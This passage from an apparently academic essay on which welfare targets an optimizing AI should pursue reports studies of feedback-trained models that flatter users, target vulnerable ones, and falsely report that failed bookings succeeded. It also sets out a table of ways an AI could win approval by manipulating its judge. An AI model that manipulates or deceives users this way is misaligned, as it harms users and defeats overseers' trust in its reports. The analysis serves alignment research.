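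One possible solution is to look for a deeper preference that stays the same. A woman who loves rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. Pettigrew doubts that the adoption case involves a constant preference like this. Another is to use the man's meta-preferences, which are his preferences about which preferences to have. But meta-preferences often change along with the preferences they are about, so becoming a parent would probably also make him glad to have a parent's values.

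Paul argues that the usual method of rational choice fails in such cases. She suggests that a person can instead choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become. It would be hard for an AI to turn this into a score, because wanting to find out doesn't show which of the two lives is better. The suggestion also gives an AI no reason to impose the change on someone who hasn't asked for it.

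Bykvist thinks that the lives can be compared. In one of his examples, a philosopher is choosing between a job in Oxford and a career as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and he will prefer whichever life he ends up living. If his actual preferences determine which life is better, the answer depends on which one he chooses, so he can't use those preferences to decide. Bykvist shows that a more serious problem arises when preferences don't reverse at all. These are a woman's attitudes to two possible lives, where positive numbers mean she is in favour of a life and zero means she is indifferent.

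| | Her attitude to life A | Her attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads life A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads life B | 8 | 6 |

She prefers A whichever life she leads, which suggests that A is better for her. But she'll be indifferent to her life if she leads A and glad of it if she leads B, which suggests that A is not better. Bykvist resolves the contradiction by comparing only her attitude to A if she leads A, which is 0, with her attitude to B if she leads B, which is 6, and concludes that B is better. On his view, how someone would feel about a life while leading a different one has no bearing on how good that life is for her. He had reached the same conclusion about prudent choice in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006).

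This would be a risky target for an AI that can decide who someone becomes. Arneson's dread of the pill would not count, because he feels it only in the life where he hasn't taken it. The AI would compare how pleased he'd be with each life and choose the one with the pill. Bykvist's theory has some protection, since he assumes the attitudes he compares are already rational, autonomous and authentic. He also says he has not dealt with the creation of new preferences or with conflicts between preferences at different times. A developer who used his theory would need a separate test for which changes were acceptable.

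Pettigrew proposes that people think of themselves as collectives made up of past, present and future selves. The self making a decision should score each option by a weighted average of the scores given by all the selves who would exist if it chose that option. For someone deciding whether to adopt a child, this lets the future parent's enthusiasm count without automatically overriding the present person's reluctance. However, Carroll and colleagues observe that someone who reconsiders the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

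Whether an AI would convert Bob depends on how much weight it gives the preferences of his natural and converted selves. Over ten steps, natural Bob scores being converted at −1,000 and converted Bob scores it at 1,000. If the AI leaves him alone, only natural Bob exists, and he scores that at 100. If the self at each step has equal weight, natural Bob gets a tenth of the total weight, so conversion scores 800 and the AI converts him. The AI leaves him alone only if natural Bob has more than 45% of the weight.

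With the weights fixed, a longer horizon doesn't reduce this protection, although it would under real-time reward. But the AI can overcome it by making the convert more enthusiastic. If the convert gave each step 1,000 instead of 100, natural Bob would need more than 90% of the weight for the protection to hold.

If Bob begins as a believer, the AI will keep him one, however it weights the selves who actually exist. Those selves are then all believers, and they give that life 1,000. Letting him recover scores 100 at most. The AI would let him recover only if it also gave weight to the Bob he would have become, but on Bykvist's view, that Bob's opinion of a life he never led is irrelevant.

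## Approval targets and manipulation of the judge

Approval is a judgement of what the AI has done, so a person can approve even when she doesn't get what she wants. Suppose Ana asks her AI to arrange a meeting with her brother, and he refuses. The AI tells her that he sounded warmer than last time and will probably change his mind, so she rates it highly. The AI would get no credit under a preference target, because Ana still wants to see her brother and he still won't see her. To score well under that target without his cooperation, the AI would have to change what she wants, whereas under an approval target it only has to change what she thinks of its work.

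Approval manipulation means obtaining a favourable judgement by influencing the judge or what the judge sees, not by doing better. One way to write a rating is

$$r = J_\theta\big(o(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is what the AI did, $o(x)$ is the part of it that the judge observes, and $J_\theta$ is how someone in state of mind $\theta$ turns what she observes into a score. Good work raises $r$ through $x$. The AI can also raise it through $o$, by controlling what the judge observes, or through $\theta$, by affecting her mood, her beliefs or her idea of good work. If many people give ratings, it can concentrate on those who are easiest to please.

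The table gives five ways of winning Ana's approval without doing better, from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Route | What the AI does | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Tells Ana that her playing is beautiful | She notices that it praises everything |
| Hiding failures | Forgets to book a lesson and says the teacher cancelled | The teacher mentions it |
| Choosing what she sees | Plays back only her best passages, then asks for a rating | She hears a full recording |
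| Singling out pliable judges | Is honest with sceptical users and flatters trusting ones like Ana | Somebody compares its conversations with different users |
| Changing her standards | Teaches her over several months that a good assistant never criticizes | Perhaps nothing, since she now endorses what it does |

The deeper routes are harder to correct. Ana would rate the AI lower if she caught it lying about her lesson, so the lie works only while she doesn't know about it. Once her standards have changed, she can know everything the AI does and still approve. One route can also lead to another, because years of flattery may teach someone to expect it.

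### A model trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would find such routes by itself if its training rewarded it for pleasing users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and rarely behaved badly in their test conversations. In most conversations, another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with new conversations. This method needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation, the kind of feedback companies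 get free from their users.

There were four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as gambling, theft or violence, and rated the chatbot highly if it supported them. One user was a pharmacist who spent much of her salary on lottery tickets and was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more. The trained model called her plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the second, users asked political questions that hinted at their opinions, and the model learned to agree strongly with those opinions, however extreme.

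In the third kind, the user wanted to book a flight or a table, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the booking, for instance by asking whether he really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In the fourth case, users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as online bingo. Those who went ahead had a good experience and so rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more users would go ahead. This is the closest of the four to reshaping, because the model made its judges, the users, happier by changing what they did in their lives.

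Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model.

Most real people probably don't want a therapist to encourage their gambling. So Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a population in which most users rated sound advice highly and only a few were vulnerable to encouragement. The model could read a short profile of each user, and the vulnerable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' bad habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

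The model learned to target vulnerable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were vulnerable and the only clue was their favourite colour, and the model learned to target the people who liked red. In another version, vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, so the model had to find out during the conversation which kind it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others.

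The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing standard safety training into every round had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having another model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before they could serve as good examples often reduced the harm but didn't remove it. In the therapy and political conversations, the veto caught much of the worst material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline examples that got through. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the veto model was worse at recognizing.

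Ordinary tests might not have revealed any of this. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference from the original model disappeared. Mixing in safety data improved the scores, but the therapy model stayed about as harmful as before.

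Williams and colleagues also asked the therapy model to write out its reasoning before it replied, and it almost always justified its harmful replies as good for the user. Written reasoning doesn't reliably show how a model reached its answer, so this isn't proof that the model believed it was helping. But a developer who checked such a system by reading its reasoning would often see it express concern for users' welfare, even when its replies were harmful.

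All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the situations were unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and risky choices don't reliably put people in a good mood. The experiments show that a simple training method can find these strategies when users reward them, but not how often real users would. They also provide little evidence about whether an AI would learn to change people's values or preferences more lastingly, which the researchers call "tampering". The models exploited weaknesses that the users already had, which the researchers call "feedback gaming". Attempts to train over conversations of up to ten turns, where slower forms of influence might be rewarded, were too unstable to show much difference.

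Models are more commonly trained on the ratings of paid annotators. This gives a model less information to exploit, because it usually has no information about the particular person who will judge it, but it can still learn tricks that work on the average annotator. In a study with real people published at about the same time, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that this kind of training can lead models to mislead the people who check their answers to factual and coding questions.

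### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Further evidence came from a widely used product. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

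OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

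The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. They relied on users' approval, which won't reveal the problem if a model has learned to please people. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users, who seemed to like it, judging by how they rated and used it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval. No test measured sycophancy directly, even though the company's own rules for its models discouraged it.

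OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help where people tire of flattery after a few weeks but, like final reward, it wouldn't help where the AI has changed what they think of flattery by then.

The company noticed the problem within three days because the behaviour was obvious. A milder version, or one that appeared with only a small minority of users, might have lasted much longer.

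### How people rate an AI that takes their side

Two large studies have since looked at what real people approve of. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared how often 11 language models and people endorsed things that users had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models still took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

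They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns. On a seven-point scale, those whose AI took their side were about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined quarrels were larger.

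Participants nonetheless preferred the AI that took their side. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to go back to it with similar questions. Some called it objective or fair. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI instead of a person lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement. It also made no difference whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like.

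If Ana asks such an AI about the quarrel with her brother, it will probably tell her that she was right. She'll rate it well, but she'll be less likely to ring him, which makes her strongest desire harder to satisfy. This may be partly because of what the AI leaves out, since the supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Ana would then be judging the advice without thinking about how her brother might see things, which might have changed her mind about it.

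These experiments compared an AI that endorsed what people had done with one that disapproved. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to take neutral replies as support. So some of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than support making them less willing. The "dependence" in the title is also a strong word for what they measured, which was trust and stated willingness to use the AI again after one exchange. They did not check whether participants later resolved their quarrels.

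In the other study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude on Anthropic's consumer service from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The researchers count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, or her value judgements or actions don't reflect her own values. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the potential for each of these.

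One model screened out conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A second, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest from none to severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic was a mild case, and confirming a delusion about a government plot was a severe one. Other severe cases were a user who systematically left moral questions to the AI (value judgements) and a user who let it make many decisions in different parts of his life (actions). On a test set, Opus 4.5's grades were within one level of human graders' more than 95% of the time.

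Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. When the AI risked distorting beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with what users already thought, and the users typically asked for that agreement and built on it.

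Sharma and colleagues compared these grades with users' ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it. They were well below average where users had acted against their own values, for example by sending an AI-written message they later regretted. This is partly because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify such cases. But the low ratings also fit the idea that approval can correct harms people notice but not those that leave them satisfied.

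These ratings are weaker evidence than an experiment. People who rate conversations aren't typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. The researchers also acknowledge that people may simply want to defer to someone. A woman who asks whether she should leave her partner may prefer a direct answer over a list of questions about her values, and that preference isn't obviously a mistake.

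Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer and use its scores as the reward, rather than relying on raw ratings alone. To test whether this would favour disempowering replies, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited them, generated 32 replies to each, and picked the replies that a preference model scored highest. The model's training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting by its scores did not much change how common disempowering replies were. That is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but it means that optimizing harder against this preference model would not have removed the problem.

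### Approval-directed agents

All of these ratings come from someone whom the AI has already influenced. The participants in the conflict study rated the AI after it had persuaded them that they were right. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a design in 2014 that tries to avoid this. He imagined a person called Hugh who oversees an AI called Arthur. Before acting, Arthur considers each available action and estimates how highly Hugh would rate it if he thought about it at length. Then it takes the action with the highest estimate:

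$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A(a)\big]$$

Here $A(a)$ is Hugh's considered rating of action $a$. It exists for every action, including the ones Arthur doesn't take, and it doesn't depend on the feedback Hugh later gives.

Suppose Hugh would normally rate action X at 0.4 and action Y at 0.5, but taking X would put him in such a good mood that he would rate everything 0.2 higher. An AI that maximizes the rating it receives would choose X, because it would get 0.6 for X and only 0.5 for Y. Arthur compares how Hugh would rate the two actions in the same mood. Y rates higher in either case, at 0.5 to 0.4 in Hugh's normal mood and 0.7 to 0.6 in a good one. Cheering Hugh up raises both ratings equally, so the ratings give Arthur no reason to do it.

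Arthur considers only its next action, but unlike a myopic system, it would still book Ana's unpleasant first violin lessons, because a thoughtful judge would rate them highly for their later benefits.

The problem returns if an action would reverse Hugh's opinion of that action. Suppose Arthur can give Hugh a drug. Without it, Hugh rates being drugged at 0 and Arthur doing nothing at 1. The drug swaps these ratings. If Arthur assigns probability $p$ to drugging Hugh, the expected rating is $p$ for the drug and $1-p$ for doing nothing, so Arthur gives Hugh the drug if it already believes that it probably will. A designer can remove this loop by defining $A(a)$ as the rating Hugh would give action $a$ if Arthur didn't take it, so that Hugh always judges the drug without having had it.

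With that definition, Arthur gains nothing by changing Hugh's standards through the action it is considering. But an AI that talks to someone every day has already affected him through its earlier actions. Using Hugh's opinions from before he met the AI would again tie him to his past. Fixing Hugh as the judge in advance also stops Arthur from seeking out a more pliable judge. This helps less in a consumer product where each user is his own judge, because some users will be easy to win over even after they have thought about it.

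Whether Arthur flatters people or hides its failures depends on how well the imagined Hugh understands the action. If Hugh knows that the booking failed, he won't approve of telling the customer that it succeeded. But if Arthur describes the action to him, it can choose what he learns, just as it could choose what to tell an ideal adviser. Keeping Hugh free of influence also doesn't remove the weaknesses he already has. Someone who has always enjoyed flattery may still approve of it after long reflection.

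The veto model in the experiments with simulated users was a crude version of an uninfluenced judge. It took no part in the conversations and had nothing to gain from a comforting reply. It stopped the model talking to the users from lying about bookings, but it failed where the manipulation looked like ordinary advice. Independence protects a judge from persuasion, but she can still fail to recognize manipulation.

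Christiano proposed letting Hugh consult AI assistants while he thinks, so that he could assess actions too complicated for him to assess alone. Some people doubt that the training methods proposed for this would work. The assistants would also strongly influence what Hugh noticed, so he would need a reason to trust them that didn't come from their advice.

Even with a perfect definition, Arthur has to predict what Hugh would say after thinking at length, probably from ratings that real people gave quickly. Suppose that 1,000 possible actions all deserve the same rating, and that Arthur's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors. The action with the highest predicted rating will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, compared with about 1.5 if there were only ten actions. The more widely Arthur searches, the more its choice depends on mistakes in its predictions.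 Arthur will then choose an action that the predictor wrongly scores as excellent, without needing to influence Hugh. Limiting Arthur to a small set of familiar actions reduces this risk, but it limits how much good Arthur can do.

The design protects the judge, who may not be the person the AI is meant to help. If Hugh came to believe that Ana would be happier without hope of a reconciliation, he might, after careful thought, approve of an AI that talked her out of that hope. If Ana is the judge, the AI may change her desires only when it predicts that she would approve of the change if she reflected on it beforehand. Arneson would presumably refuse his pill under that test. Charlie, who at first endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought, might refuse his therapist's help too.

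## Objective-list targets and the remaking of people to fit the list

An AI can't raise its score on an objective-list target by winning someone over, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Suppose the score depends on Ana's knowledge, achievements, friendships, health and virtue. Praising her violin playing adds nothing, because she plays no better afterwards. Giving her a new desire about the moon also adds nothing, and making her blissful adds nothing or, if pleasure is on the list, only a limited amount. Alice's assistant, which soothed her worries while she went on eating badly, would score poorly because her health got worse.

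Some tricks that work under other targets would lower Ana's score on an objective list. If the AI lies to her, she loses knowledge. If it puts her in Nozick's experience machine, she loses her friends and achieves nothing.

How much protection this gives depends on how the items combine. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes a list of achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. He leaves open how much each item matters, and whether a good life needs all of them or could consist mostly of one, so a programmer has to decide. If the target adds up the items, the AI will put its effort into whichever is easiest to supply. If the target is Ana's score on her worst item, the AI can't neglect any of them. But every item is partly a fact about Ana, so the AI can still raise the score by changing her.

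### The items one by one

The easiest way to increase Ana's knowledge is to implant trivia, such as the number of bricks in every house on her street. List theorists can exclude this. *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (Rice 2013) lists only meaningful knowledge, and Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), gives more weight to general principles that explain many other things a person knows. The AI would then implant knowledge of physics instead.

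Philosophers disagree about whether implanted beliefs are knowledge. Keith Lehrer (1990) imagines Mr Truetemp, who has a device in his head that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature. Mr Truetemp doesn't know about the device or why he has these beliefs. Lehrer denies that he knows the temperature, but philosophers who think knowledge only requires a reliable source can say he does. If Lehrer is right, the AI would also have to implant the reasons for each belief, which would take more work but may not be a different kind of work.

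Fletcher suggests a reason to leave knowledge off the list. When knowing something seems to benefit a person, she has usually achieved an intellectual goal or exercised an intellectual virtue, so a separate entry for knowledge would count the same good twice. Removing that entry would stop an AI from meeting the target through trivial knowledge, such as brick counts, but the AI could still look for shortcuts to achievement and virtue.

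Achievements have to be difficult. If the AI counts whatever Ana finds impressive, it can lower her standards until playing a simple scale impresses her. Gwen Bradford, in *Achievement* (2015), bases difficulty on effort instead. But the effort a task takes depends on who is doing it. Climbing the stairs can be an achievement for someone recovering from surgery. An AI that counted only effort would have a reason to weaken Ana's fingers, so that every tune was a struggle. If it counted only her results in violin exams, it could give her drugs or implants that let her pass without trying. Requiring both effort and a high standard would rule out these two shortcuts and make teaching her much more attractive. The AI's best remaining shortcut might be to give her a compulsion to practise for ten hours a day.

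Friendship is harder to supply because it depends on other people. The AI could make Ana so sociable that she became devoted to anyone who sat next to her, and introduce her to someone it had altered in the same way. It could also alter her brother, who has refused to meet her. A preference target gives the AI a reason to alter him if Ana wants to be reconciled with him, but a list that includes family relationships does so even if she doesn't. If the programmer's definition of friendship is loose enough, the AI could offer itself as the friend.

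Altering people seems least objectionable when the item on the list is health, since doctors already alter bodies. A vaccine changes Ana's immune system, and few people would call that tampering. But many threats to health come from things people enjoy. The AI could remove Alice's taste for unhealthy food, which would be close to what she asked for. Removing a mountaineer's love of climbing would raise her health score just as surely, but it would take away what she cared about most.

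An AI could raise a person's virtue by installing dispositions. Aristotle thought that a virtuous person chooses good actions for their own sake and from a settled character, which people acquire through practice. The AI could install that character overnight. Ana would wake up generous and give money away because she thought it right. If virtue consists only in present dispositions, she would be as virtuous as someone who spent twenty years learning to be generous. A list theorist can require that virtue be learned through practice, but the target would then have to include how a person acquired a trait as well as whether she has it.

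### Perfecting human nature

Critics often complain that lists are arbitrary. Fletcher replies that every theory has to stop explaining somewhere, and that hedonists can't say much about why pleasure is good for people either. Perfectionists, by contrast, hold that a good human life develops human nature to a high degree, and that items belong on the list because they are forms of that development.

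Hurka identifies human nature with properties that are essential to humans and that they have as living things. He derives three kinds of excellence from it: excellence of the body, in forming beliefs, and in forming and carrying out plans. He presents this perfectionism as an account of a good human life, not of welfare. Others have used perfectionism as a theory of welfare, and Laukkonen and colleagues treat it as a separate family alongside hedonism, desire theories and objective lists.

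An AI with a perfectionist target might try to change human nature so that it was easier to perfect. Suppose it altered people until they could hardly reason and their most distinctive ability was sunbathing. On Hurka's definition, this would replace humans with creatures of another kind rather than change human nature, because humans can't lack an essential property. If the target is defined by the new creatures' own nature, they could meet it very well, and the AI would have done to a whole species what preference editing does to one person. If it is defined by human nature, they would fall far short. This second standard gives the AI a reason not to make the alteration, but it also means that an ability unlike anything in present human nature could never count in anyone's favour.

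Some philosophers, such as Philippa Foot in *Natural Goodness* (2001), don't rely on essential properties. Foot judges a living thing by its species' characteristic way of life, which is not a statistical average. By this standard, deep roots are good in an oak. But a species' way of life can change over many generations, and an AI that altered everyone might change ours much faster. A programmer could keep the standard from changing by tying it to human life as it is now, but that would be a form of lock-in for the whole species.

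### Improving people against their will

Under a preference target, Ana's refusal at least counts as a frustrated desire, and under an approval target it counts as a low rating. Under a list target, her refusal makes no difference unless it affects one of the items. If she is happy with two close friends and doesn't want to be more sociable, an AI that counts friendships will make her more sociable anyway.

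List theorists needn't approve of remaking people to fit the list. Fletcher points out that accepting a list, like accepting any other theory of welfare, doesn't justify imposing its goods on anyone. He adds that hedonism also counts something as good for people whether or not they want it. If an ascetic avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul, a hedonist still has to say that any pleasure the ascetic feels is good for him. Fletcher therefore regards hedonism as a list with one item.

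This is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't help someone who builds an AI to maximize the list, because the AI has a reason to impose the goods on Ana and no reason not to. In one respect, she may be worse off than under an AI that maximizes pleasure, which would at least leave her feeling wonderful. If happiness is a minor item on the list, the AI could leave her miserable while making her learned, fit and popular.

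Maximizing a list could also make people more alike. An AI that helps people as they are has to work with their differences. Ana has a good ear, so the violin may be the easiest way for her to achieve something, while her brother may do better as a gardener. Once the AI can easily change people's talents and interests, it no longer has to choose achievements that suit the ones they already have. If one combination of talents and interests scores highest for the least effort, the AI will give it to everyone. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill compared human nature to a tree that has to grow in its own way, and objected to treating it as a machine to be built from a model.

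There are countless ways to be a good friend or to achieve something difficult, as a list theorist could point out, but a target that scores them all equally gives the AI no reason to preserve the variety. A milder form of this problem may already exist. Laukkonen and colleagues cite research showing that leading language models are far more homogeneous than human populations, and warn that efforts to promote flourishing could degenerate into "homogenized moralizing".

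### Goods that leave a person cold

The best-known objection to objective lists is that they can count something as good for a person even if it means nothing to her. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if she were rational and aware. He thought that denying this would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

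In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo illustrates the worry with a woman whose work bores her, whose family manipulates her and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist that her work, family and religion were good for her in themselves merely because such things are on a list.

Dale Dorsey turns Railton's thought into a strict requirement that nothing is good for a person unless she values it. Fanciullo thinks this goes too far. Babies and cats probably don't value anything in the relevant sense, but happiness is still good for them. And someone who spent her whole life dancing, reading and eating well, and enjoyed all of it, would surely be better off than someone who stared at a wall, even if she didn't value enjoyment. Fanciullo requires only that having the good involve some positive feeling. Motivation alone isn't enough, and he illustrates this with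 Warren Quinn's example of a man who feels compelled to turn on every radio he sees but finds nothing appealing about it. Fanciullo denies that the man benefits when he succeeds.

List theorists have answered Railton in different ways. Fletcher chose a list on which every item already includes a favourable attitude. Ana can't have a friend without feeling affection, and she can't achieve something without having aimed at it. So no one can have the goods on Fletcher's list and be indifferent to everything about them. Rice instead holds that the basic goods benefit people whatever their attitudes towards them. Alwood (2023) argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory has to allow some alienation, and the case of the ascetic who wants no pleasure supports him. If he is right, the objection can't count against lists alone.

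Fletcher's answer is attractive as philosophy, and it would improve an AI's target. An AI that had to secure Ana's affection as well as her company couldn't score well by pushing her into a friendship she hated. But it could create the affection by editing her preferences, and it could do the same for any other good that had to appeal to her. An AI that might otherwise have made Ana sociable but left her longing for solitude would now remove the longing too. Fanciullo's version would require the smallest edit, since even a slight positive feeling is enough. That leniency is an advantage for his purpose, which is to set a condition on theories of welfare rather than a target for an AI.

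A programmer could count only the attitudes Ana had before the AI affected her. This would stop the AI from manufacturing the appeal, but it would give up one of the main attractions of a list. A list theorist can normally say that the orphan who became a monk is missing something, even though no other life appeals to him, but not if the list counts only what already appeals to him. Railton's condition, that the person be rational and aware, might allow the theorist to say it again, but someone would then have to work out what an informed monk would like, with all the difficulties of the ideal adviser. The same choice arises for hybrid theories, which combine objective goods with a favourable response to them.

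### Autonomy as one more item

An obvious remedy is to add autonomy to the list, as Rice does. The AI would then lose some points for remaking Ana against her will. The table gives invented scores from 0 to 10 for four items.

| What the AI does | Achievement | Friendship | Virtue | Autonomy | Total | Lowest item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 19 | 2 |
| Helps Ana | 6 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 27 | 6 |
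| Remakes her against her will | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Remakes her and inflates the autonomy measure | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 36 | 9 |

If the AI maximizes the total, it remakes her. Compared with being helped, she loses five points of autonomy and gains eight on the other items. A programmer could give autonomy a weight $w$ and leave the rest at 1. Helping then scores $19 + 8w$ and remaking her scores $27 + 3w$, so the AI helps only if $w$ is greater than 1.6. But any given weight provides less protection as the list becomes more complete, because each extra item on which remaking her scores three points more than helping raises the required weight by 0.6. With ten more such items, autonomy would need a weight above 7.6.

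Some philosophers would accept the trade in extreme cases. Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) imagine a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts. It changes a person's mind, without their noticing, only when they are about to do something gravely wrong, such as commit murder. They argue that freedom is only one value among others and that preventing terrible acts could be worth some loss of it. Their machine intervenes very rarely and does so to protect potential victims, whereas an AI that maximizes a list would make the same kind of trade to improve Ana's violin playing.

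If the target is the score of the lowest item, helping Ana scores 6 and remaking her scores 3, so the AI helps her. In the last row of the table, however, the AI also changes whatever the programmer uses to measure autonomy, and remaking her scores higher under both rules.

How easily an AI could do this depends on the measure. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that developers could track short-term signs of long-term flourishing, including a person's sense of autonomy and a shift from impulsive desires to reflective ones. These may be sensible signs when a system is trying to help, but an AI optimizing for them could make Ana feel in charge while it steered her, or change her reflective desires to match what she was already doing. If the measure counts her options, the AI can raise the count by adding trivial ones, such as more kinds of toothpaste.

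A stricter measure would take into account how Ana came to have her values, and would count any manipulation against the AI however she felt about it later. That is harder to fake, but it still allows gains in autonomy to offset losses. If the AI could manipulate Ana once to get her away from a controlling partner, and so give her years of independent life, she would gain far more autonomy than she lost. Some people would call that a rescue, but the same calculation would also favour manipulating her whenever the AI predicted a net gain. This would be equally true if autonomy were the AI's only objective.

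### Proposals for AI that supports flourishing

Recent proposals for AI that supports flourishing don't involve building a machine that maximizes a list. Ruan says explicitly that nobody should use Flourishing Value Theory, the paper's account of value, as a model's only reward. The theory covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and more dimensions could be added. Evaluators would report each dimension separately. They could combine the results into a score for a particular decision, but the score would be secondary to the full profile.

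Ruan also proposes minimum levels, or floors, below which gains elsewhere can't compensate for a loss. The floors for agency include freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, the ability to leave, and the right to appeal to a human. In Ana's table, a floor of 5 for autonomy would rule out remaking her against her will, however much the other items improved. This improves on giving autonomy a weight. But Ruan allows institutions to implement a floor in several ways, from a veto to a steep penalty. A steep penalty is less safe than a veto because an optimizer will still breach the floor if it gains enough elsewhere.

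Neither kind of floor works if the AI can corrupt the measurement. Ruan concedes that people will game flourishing metrics that become targets, and recommends independent audits, changing indicators and evidence from several sources. These would make it harder to inflate a score, but Ruan acknowledges they can't eliminate the problem.

Anderson and colleagues want developers to train for helpfulness, emotional support, truthfulness, well-calibrated uncertainty and agency as separate targets, and to place explicit bounds on failures such as manipulation. They don't specify what counts as manipulation or where the bounds should lie. An AI could also improve some of the outcomes they suggest measuring by changing the person. One is reduced regret, which an AI could achieve by helping Ana make better decisions or by persuading her that her bad ones were fine. Another measure is the Satisfaction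 with Life Scale, on which people rate how far they agree with statements such as that their lives are close to their ideal. An AI could raise Ana's score by improving her life or by lowering her ideal. Anderson and colleagues propose using such scales first to evaluate systems, and as training signals only where researchers have validated them. But validating a scale on people whom no AI was trying to influence might not show how well it would work once an AI was trained to raise its scores.

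They also cite an experiment by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in which people readily followed personal advice from AI but their well-being did not improve. So current systems may influence people more easily than they benefit them.

Laukkonen and colleagues treat manipulation as a problem for safety research, and they want work on flourishing to complement that research. They list transparency requirements, training a model's character, and adding friction to its use as typical remedies. They also suggest that a system drawn towards supporting people's flourishing might be less prone to flattery in the first place. They base this on an analogy with positive psychology, which has reduced some psychiatric symptoms by building up people's strengths, but the suggestion remains a conjecture about AI.

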